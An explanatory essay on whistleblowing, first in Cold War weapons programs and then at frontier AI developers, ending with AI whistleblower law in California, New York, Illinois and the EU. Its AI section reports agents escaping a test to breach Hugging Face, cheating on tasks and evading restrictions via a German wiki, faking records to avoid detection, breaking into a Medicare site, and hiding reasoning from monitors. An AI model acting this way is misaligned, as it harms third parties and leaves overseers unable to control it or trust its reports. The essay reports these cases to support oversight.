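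A prosecutor who charges someone with revealing a state secret has to admit that the secret exists. The Russian authorities partly avoided this by classifying the charge against Mirzayanov, who was not allowed to know its specifics, the NZ Herald reports. In public, the security ministry said only that he had disclosed information "about developments in the field of chemical technology." The trial was also closed. Mirzayanov called it a Stalinist farce in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'* (1994), and was jailed a second time for refusing to attend.

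Russia's chief prosecutor dropped all charges against Mirzayanov in March 1994. He then sued, and a Moscow court awarded him 30 million roubles, about $15,500, from the prosecutor's office and his former institute, according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*. Another court overturned the award. The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* quotes the objection that many other people would claim damages if he succeeded. Mirzayanov has lived in the United States since 1996.

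In 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, the Russian Foreign Ministry said several times that Novichok did not exist. Proekt, a Russian investigative news outlet, contrasted this with Mirzayanov's trial, where the state had accused him of disclosing information about the same poison.

The government's more serious defense in the 1990s was that it had never given up defensive research on chemical weapons, and that it had no duty to report Novichok because it was not stockpiling any. "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules," said General Anatoly Kuntsevich, Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament. If he was right, Mirzayanov, much like Vanunu, had exposed a danger and a deception but no breach of a treaty.

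Mirzayanov and Vanunu both gave weapons secrets to the press and faced secret trials, but Mirzayanov spent about 40 days in prison and Vanunu spent 18 years. Foreign governments probably explain much of the difference. Wise credits Western pressure for the end of Mirzayanov's case, and Yeltsin's Russia needed Western goodwill. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, most Western governments did not want to press Israel about its nuclear weapons while they were also pressing it to give up territory. Governments' self-interest had also helped Pasechnik and Alibek.

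### Making it a duty to report

Proposals to protect insiders started from the problem that inspectors might miss a few hidden bombs even if countries agreed to give up nuclear weapons, and a few would be enough to threaten everyone else. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that citizens could help monitor such an agreement, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton University workshop.

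Seymour Melman, a professor at Columbia University, developed the idea of having citizens report violations of a disarmament agreement in his 1958 study *Inspection for Disarmament*. He and Lewis Bohn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called it "inspection by the people". They thought most people wanted nuclear disarmament and would feel morally obliged to report a violation, even by their own country, if the agreement required governments to protect people who did.

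A poll taken that year in six countries seemed to support them. Rotblat (1993) reports in *Societal Verification* that clear majorities in every country favored a duty to report secret nuclear weapons work, and that at least half of the people asked said they would do so themselves. The figure was 84 percent among scientists and engineers, compared with 69 percent among everyone else.

Such answers are a poor guide to what people do. If 69 percent of the Soviet germ program's 65,000 staff had reported it, there would have been about 45,000 reports. Many of the staff did not know what the program was for, and Soviet law would have punished anyone who spoke, whereas the poll covered only democracies. But even in a democracy, answering a poll carries none of the risks of reporting a secret program.

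Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, turned the idea into legal text in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a stronger United Nations. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The UN would offer informants rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families, and no country could penalize the informants. In 1961, Szilard proposed that the accused government pay the informant a million dollars, tax-free, which the informant would return if the report proved wrong.

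Bohn wanted to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors. He also wanted to oblige governments to publicize the law, and to treat a failure to do so as a major violation. Pasechnik's case shows why publicity matters. He had run an institute for years without knowing that a treaty banned its work.

Interest faded in the 1960s as hopes for general disarmament collapsed, Americans worried about spying, and governments came to rely on satellites. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, revived the idea after the Cold War and named it "societal verification". He wanted a treaty clause that would make reporting both a right and a duty under each country's law, so that it would no longer count as treason. He also suggested that scientists' organizations watch for specialists who changed jobs or stopped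 publishing, and for institutes that recruited more young engineers than their stated work required. Dieter Deiseroth, a German judge, took up the idea in 2000 and stressed that whistleblowers need legal protection.

The most detailed version is in the model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft by disarmament campaigners that the United Nations circulated at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia. Under the draft, the duty to report a violation would override secrecy laws and employment contracts. Governments could not prosecute people for reporting, employers could not discriminate against them, and every other member state would have to give them asylum if they were in danger. People who confessed to their own part in a violation before the treaty's agency learned of it elsewhere might escape punishment, which could have mattered to someone like Kamel or Alibek. The draft leaves some points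 undecided, including rewards and the confidentiality of reports.

No government has had to follow this draft. In 2017, while more than a hundred countries were negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Mian and colleagues called for a "Rotblat clause" requiring national laws that would impose the duty and protect people who fulfilled it. The negotiators did not agree to one, even though no nuclear-armed country was taking part.

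### The trouble with closed states

The main objection is that people are least likely to report violations in the countries where outsiders most need them to. Rotblat tried to answer this, using Iraq as his example. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, he argued, other countries would assume it wanted a bomb and would cut off the imports it needed. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory. Citizens could take their information there, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

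Iraq in the 1990s was a partial test of this argument. UN inspectors were working in the country, but Kamel talked to them only after he had crossed the border. Iraq had not passed the law Rotblat wanted, so Rotblat could fairly have said that his proposal was untried. Still, a legal right to report would have meant little in a country where a man's family could announce on television that anyone was free to kill him.

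False reports are another difficulty. Rotblat thought that rewards might encourage them, and suggested ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies. Ignoring anonymous reports would stop some hoaxes, but it would also exclude frightened people in closed states with true reports. Offering asylum would protect honest insiders but could also attract someone like Curveball, who probably invented his story about germ laboratories to stay in Germany.

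A group of experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, largely gave up on the idea of a duty to report. Several of them came from US government agencies. NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) observes that most countries would treat such reporting as espionage or treason. In 2012, Russia had widened its definition of treason to include helping international organizations against its security. Asylum and witness protection would be very hard to provide, and many potential informants would not trust them. The group accepted that a treaty could require countries to pass laws protecting informants, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to ban their citizens from making chemical weapons. But it thought those laws would have to exclude anyone who disclosed classified information, because governments would not agree otherwise.

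That is probably realistic about what governments would sign, but it would leave out the people with the most to report. Almost everything Vanunu and Mirzayanov revealed was secret.

NTI instead redefined societal verification as governments' use of information the public already produces, such as social media posts and experts' analyses of commercial satellite images. This takes much less courage. The *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* workshop report finds that most analysts who do this work are in the United States and Western Europe, and that they tend to study countries their own governments already distrust. They would have had little encouragement to look closely at Dimona in 1985, and satellite images could not have shown them its six underground floors.

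## What could an AI developer hide, and who has exposed it so far?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. It could hide how capable its unreleased models are, how much they speed up its own research, which safety tests they failed, and what went wrong when its staff used them.

Some of this became public in 2026. Outsiders were the first to reveal several incidents, because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into their computers or posted on their websites. Insiders then revealed how much a company had known and for how long. But many of the insiders who drew the most attention shared their judgment of the danger without revealing any hidden facts.

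### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a model once its developer releases it. But developers also use unreleased models, some of which they never release, for their own coding and research. Only staff and invited evaluators see how a model behaves during this internal deployment.

| Hidden fact | Staff who would know | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of unreleased models | Researchers who train and test them, executives | Results the company chooses to show |
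| How far AI speeds up research | Research managers, whoever allocates the computing power | Hiring, pace of new releases |
| Failed safety tests | Safety testers, whoever approves releases | Reports on models that the company releases |
| Incidents during internal deployment | Security staff, anyone who reads the agents' logs | Damage outside the company |

Companies give away part of the first secret because they like to show what their models can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An outsider can conclude that the model is extremely good at mathematics, but can't tell how good it is at breaking into computers or deceiving its testers.

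Even insiders would find it hard to measure how much AI agents speed up a company's own research. A research manager could say how many experiments the agents ran last month, but would also have to estimate how long people would have taken to do the same work without the agents. Two honest insiders might give quite different figures for the speedup.

Developers publish some safety results when they release a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", according to a letter from US senator Blumenthal (2026). If a model fails badly and is never released, its developer may not publish a report on it, so outsiders may never see the worst results.

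A developer can hide incidents just as easily. Representative Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI listing what it still had not told Congress after a serious incident that July. He did not know how often its models had reached the internet from training or testing without permission, or how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authority. He had asked for the logs but had not received them.

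### Chips, power, hiring and publications

Outsiders can estimate how much computing a developer could do, much as physicists used the power of Dimona's reactor to limit how much plutonium Israel could have made. Suppose that a data center draws 100 megawatts, which analysts might judge from its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and cooling. It can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in a long training run. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site could do:

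100 megawatts / 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 71,000 chips

71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 calculations

This sets an upper limit on how much training the developer could have done there. But the developer might have used the chips only to answer customers' questions for all 100 days. Two developers with identical buildings can also end up with very different models, because training methods differ and companies keep their best methods secret.

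Job advertisements can reveal that a company is starting a new team. They will be less useful as AI does more of the work, since a company that doubles its research output with agents may not need to hire anyone. Rotblat wanted people to watch for scientists who stopped publishing. This had worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. But AI companies already withhold a great deal for commercial reasons, so outsiders can infer much less from a lack of papers.

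### How long would a secret last?

As with the weapons programs, if N people know a secret and each has a probability p of disclosing it in any year, the expected wait for a disclosure is 1/(N × p) years. Nobody has measured p for AI companies. Suppose it is 1 in 200, far higher than either estimate for Biopreparat, because an American engineer who talks to a reporter usually risks a job, while a Soviet scientist risked prison or worse.

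| People who know | Expected wait | Chance of a disclosure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 99% |
| 100 | 2 years | 39% |
| 20 | 10 years | 10% |
| 5 | 40 years | 2% |

The last column probably matters more than the average wait. Biopreparat was still working on germ weapons after 15 years, so Pasechnik's information was useful. But an AI developer may replace a dangerous model with a stronger one within months.

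A company that has suffered a leak may tell fewer people its next secret. Automation could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a project needs 100 people who understand it, and AI takes over four-fifths of their work, perhaps 20 will remain. The expected wait for a leak grows from two years to ten.

This assumes that the agents don't report anything themselves. Casar writes that in the July incident, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, some faked records to avoid detection, and none alerted a human.

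Sometimes nobody at the developer even knows about an incident. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026, but the company says it did not find out until August. By that account, no OpenAI employee could have reported the break-in for at least six weeks, regardless of their courage or legal protection.

### The exit agreements of 2024

The first widely known disclosure by AI insiders was about limits on what insiders could say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed.

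Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

Documents confirmed this hidden fact, and the company changed its policy within weeks. The agreements had also lowered the chance that insiders would speak out, because few people will risk most of their savings to criticize a company publicly.

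Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same month. According to *OpenAI exodus*, an online discussion of the departures, he said the company had starved his team of resources and broken a public commitment to give it computing power. He was giving his opinion of the company's priorities, but also making a factual claim that its records could confirm or refute.

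In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and to let staff go public if those channels failed.

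The signers revealed none of the information they wrote about, so readers had to take their word that there was something to disclose. They could hardly be expected to disclose secrets before they had the protection they were asking for. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* places the letter in a familiar pattern, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, some of its members speak out, and the company then breaks up the team.

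OpenAI had also dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that spring. The blogger thezvi summarized Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*, warning that it was only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo criticizing the company's security, and that OpenAI later accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers. A very similar dispute broke out in 2026.

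### Agents on other people's computers

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, caught an AI agent breaking into its systems. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models, including an unreleased one running without the usual safety filters, had escaped from a closed test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

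OpenAI had not kept the breach secret for long, because its staff had only just worked out what had happened. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already cancelled them. They realized only then that both companies were investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued both times. Some employees may therefore have seen part of the problem earlier without understanding it.

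Two other incidents became public that September.

| Incident | Who noticed it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki, from May | The site's moderator, later OpenAI and outside researchers | The outside researchers |
| Australian Medicare statistics site, June | OpenAI, in August | Australia's prime minister |

Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the German incident by searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that they discovered more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a site for programmers. The agents had turned it into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The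 site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents made backups.

The researchers had no inside source for their main finding. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterward. The researchers' method was much like technical collection against a weapons program, except that the evidence was on a public website.

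Insiders supplied information that the researchers could not get from the wiki. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Four said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. The employees' visits to the site give some independent support to the claim that officials knew, but outsiders have no similar way to check the claim of internal resistance. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to admit it needed to get better at reporting such events.

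The Australian case is less damaging to OpenAI than the other two. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a public Medicare statistics website and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company notified the agency on 10 September through an email address for public tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. These details come from government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline.

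According to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent accessed patient records.

Koch and two co-authors use these incidents to argue, in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that companies share only what they want to. The first two incidents support the argument fairly well. In the third, OpenAI found the breach itself and told the victim, though it took about a month to do so.

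In all three incidents, the agents left traces on someone else's computers. An agent that misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network would leave no such traces for outsiders to find, so these cases are little evidence of how many others outsiders missed. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

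OpenAI did let METR and another research group, Redwood, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Casar says they got six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had written, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not look into what agents had done in May. METR listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Much of the answer soon came from the wiki. An anonymous OpenAI employee had already disclosed, correctly, that "related incidents have been happening for a while," in a brief remark that Blumenthal quotes from *Time* magazine.

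### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around 1 October. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a company spokesperson says the three broke OpenAI's rules on handling sensitive information.

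The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see. They also said that the way OpenAI had handled the matter was making colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes the letter and each researcher's account:

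- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she said, and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Koch and his co-authors add that, according to Balesni, the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups.

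OpenAI denied retaliating. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak and OpenAI may be describing the same conduct. If he told METR something that his managers had not approved, he could see that as part of his job even if OpenAI called it a breach of its rules. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what he shared and what the rules were. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep those details private, but while it does, its remaining employees cannot tell which conversations with an auditor might get them dismissed. Whoever is right, they are likely to tell auditors less.

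The letter revealed little about OpenAI's models. Besides the facts of the dismissals, it mostly contained judgments about the company's culture and requests to protect outside auditing. Korbak had probably done more to expose hidden facts through his ordinary work with METR, whose report made public much of what is known about how the agents behaved.

### A resignation and anonymous warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and of "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone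 whether to build such systems.

These are judgments, and people outside the companies had been making similar ones for years. Coxon also made a claim about his colleagues. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might kill everyone before the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), confirmed this about himself the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, a personal estimate that nobody can check. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." That is closer to a statement of fact about his employer, and he made it openly while still working there.

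An employee can also know hidden facts and leave without revealing any. Someone who wrote a company's safety reports, for example, would probably know whether the reports left out any failed tests. If that person quit and complained only about the company's culture, the public still would not know.

Judgments like these still have some value, because the person may be relying on facts they aren't free to disclose. But listeners can't check a judgment as they could check the institutes Pasechnik named or the plant Vanunu photographed, so they have to decide how far to trust the person.

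Mills's Axios article of 24 November is based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. They also described a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An evaluator with enough access could test much of this. The sources also said that the models could not be released safely and that executives had lost touch with the danger, but those claims are judgments.

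Some of the two dozen may have attended the same meetings or read the same test results, so they may not be independent sources. But they were describing two competing companies, and the Hugging Face attack had already shown that an unreleased model could escape from a test.

Neither company's published reply denied the central claims. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Two days later, Novara Media described all the sources as employees, although Mills had said only that they were familiar with the internal debates.

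### Should the witnesses leave?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Departures might slow or embarrass a company, and people who have left can often speak more freely. But the people Bengio was addressing are also the most likely to notice a danger and report it.

The formula can show how much their departure might matter. Suppose that 100 people know about a failed safety test. Twenty of them care enough about safety that each has a 2 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year, while each of the other 80 has a chance of 1 in 800:

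20 × 0.02 + 80 × 0.00125 = 0.5 disclosures a year

The expected wait is two years. If the twenty leave without saying anything, the rate falls to 0.1 a year and the expected wait grows to ten years, even though four-fifths of the witnesses remain.

If the twenty instead disclosed the failed test as they left, the public would learn about it at once, so Bengio's advice could produce more disclosures in the short run. Coxon's resignation is not very encouraging on this point, since his judgments drew most of the attention. People who leave also stop learning new facts. Khidir Hamza's knowledge of Iraq's nuclear program was already years old when he took it to officials in Washington. In AI, an insider's knowledge can go out of date much faster. Someone who resigned in September 2026 could not have seen how a model trained that November behaved in tests.

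## What legal protection do AI insiders have?

AI insiders have fairly good legal protection in some places when they report that their employer has broken a law, and much less when they report a danger that breaks no law. As of December 2026, California is the only American state with whistleblower rules for AI developers in force. Similar rules take effect in Illinois on 1 January 2027, New York's AI law has none, and federal rules are still only proposals. Someone who takes a secret straight to a journalist, as Vanunu did, can count on little protection anywhere.

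The laws differ most in how serious or unlawful a matter must be before they protect the person who reports it. Like Vanunu, AI staff may well have something to report that is dangerous but legal, because few laws limit what a developer may build or how fast.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic danger, breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Lawsuit, early court orders, legal fees |
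| California, general law | Any employee | Any breach of the law | Government agencies, managers | Lawsuit, fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of the law, substantial and specific danger to the public | Public bodies, supervisors | Lawsuit |
| Illinois, general law, with SB 315 from January 2027 | Employees, some contractors | Breaches of the law, substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, managers, perhaps anyone for breaches of SB 315 | Reinstatement, back pay, up to $20,000 more |
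| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities, the public as a last resort | Set by each country |

### Who can report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A 100-megawatt data center like the one in the earlier example could perform that many in about 40 days. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. METR lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that such laws govern.

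Legislators narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. One of the changes they made to meet opponents' objections removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The final law gives its special protection only to a "covered employee", defined in FindLaw's copy of the law as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

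Nobody knows how many employees SB 53 protects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A court could also limit protection to the safety team, or to the team members who deal with catastrophic risks. On a narrow reading, the researchers who train a model would not qualify, although they may be the first to notice what it can do.

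Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 made that protection much more useful to AI staff by giving developers new legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

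California's general whistleblower law also bars employers from retaliating against an employee because a family member made a report under that law, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. The Institute for Law & AI overlooks this when it criticizes SB 53 for leaving out family members, though its criticism is fair for reports of dangers that break no law.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

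A covered employee who wants to report a legal danger must have reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

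- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

This leaves out much that might worry an employee. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a risk of 49 deaths is too small, and hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. The Institute calls the 50-death threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York, where serious harm to one person can be enough.

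The definition also sets no minimum probability. An employee who sees a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people cannot tell from the text whether that risk is "material".

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the test could be to meet. An employee who foresaw it could have warned of an unsupervised cyberattack, which fits the definition, but would have had difficulty arguing that the damage might exceed $1 billion.

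Covered employees can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own safety reports. The Institute adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee could therefore make a fully protected report to officials who could do very little about it.

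If the developer retaliates, the employee has a reasonably strong case. Under the section that FindLaw reproduces, the employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, such as a dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can step in before the trial, but must first consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

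The fine for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent. It is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Breaking SB 53's other rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

### New York left whistleblowers out

Summaries of New York's RAISE Act differ on whether it protects whistleblowers. METR treats the act as nearly the same as SB 53 and includes whistleblower protections when describing these laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped them.

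The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, incident reports, penalties and fees, but none on whistleblowers. It also gives individuals no right to sue over breaches. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

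However, the act preserves rights under other laws, and New York's general whistleblower law is broad. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* protects employees, including former employees and independent contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They normally have to raise the matter with a supervisor before going to a public body, but not if the danger is imminent or if the supervisor already knows and will not act.

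New York's whistleblower law doesn't mention AI, but it protects more people than SB 53 does, and at a lower threshold. The RAISE Act will help further from January, because it gives developers duties similar to California's, and staff will be able to report breaches.

### Illinois has two overlapping laws

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act copies most of the whistleblower section of California's SB 53, including the narrow definition of a covered employee and the harm threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. It leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof and early court orders. It also creates no right to sue, so employees who suffer retaliation would have to sue under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

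The Whistleblower Act already protects more people than SB 315 will. Since January 2025, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, it has protected employees who in good faith report a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety." It also covers contractors unless they are genuinely independent of the employer. An employee who wins a claim can get reinstatement, back pay with interest, damages of up to $10,000 and another $10,000 as a penalty. Threatening to report someone to the immigration authorities counts as retaliation under the act, which matters to AI researchers working on visas.

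SB 315's most unusual addition is a clause protecting employees who disclose any violation of the AI law in good faith. METR notes that the clause does not specify whom employees must tell, so it may protect someone who goes to the press. No court has interpreted the clause, and it covers only disclosures of violations. There will be fewer violations to report in 2027 because SB 315 does not require developers to have a safety framework until January 2028.

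Legislators also meant to keep employees' reports out of public records, but the exemption refers to the wrong section of the act. A reporter or a rival company might try to use that mistake to obtain a report.

### Breaches of the EU's AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. On the same day, the European AI Office gained the power to enforce the act's rules for the most capable models.

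The directive covers far more people than the American laws. It can protect contractors, volunteers, unpaid trainees, shareholders and former staff if they learned of the breach through work, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report to their employer or directly to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

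An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had a different reason. Each member state sets compensation and penalties in its own law.

The directive has no equivalent of the American protection for reporting dangers that break no law, so the protection it offers depends heavily on how much the AI Act forbids. It also does little for most people who work in California because, as METR explains, it applies to employees whose contracts are under EU law. Anyone can send a report through the AI Office's online tool, but an engineer in San Francisco could not rely on the directive to protect her from being fired for it.

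### The companies' own channels

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers and violations internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter, but it doesn't share a report with anyone the report accuses.

An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone who used the channel honestly could therefore have no claim if the company identified and dismissed them.

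Developers have also made their own promises. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Also in October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

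A company can normally rewrite its own policy. But in California, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a developer that puts a reporting policy in its framework is legally bound by it. Any employee could then report a breach of that policy as a violation of the law.

### Proposals in Congress

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report a danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal law covering "substantial and specific" dangers protects only government employees. Laws for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud.

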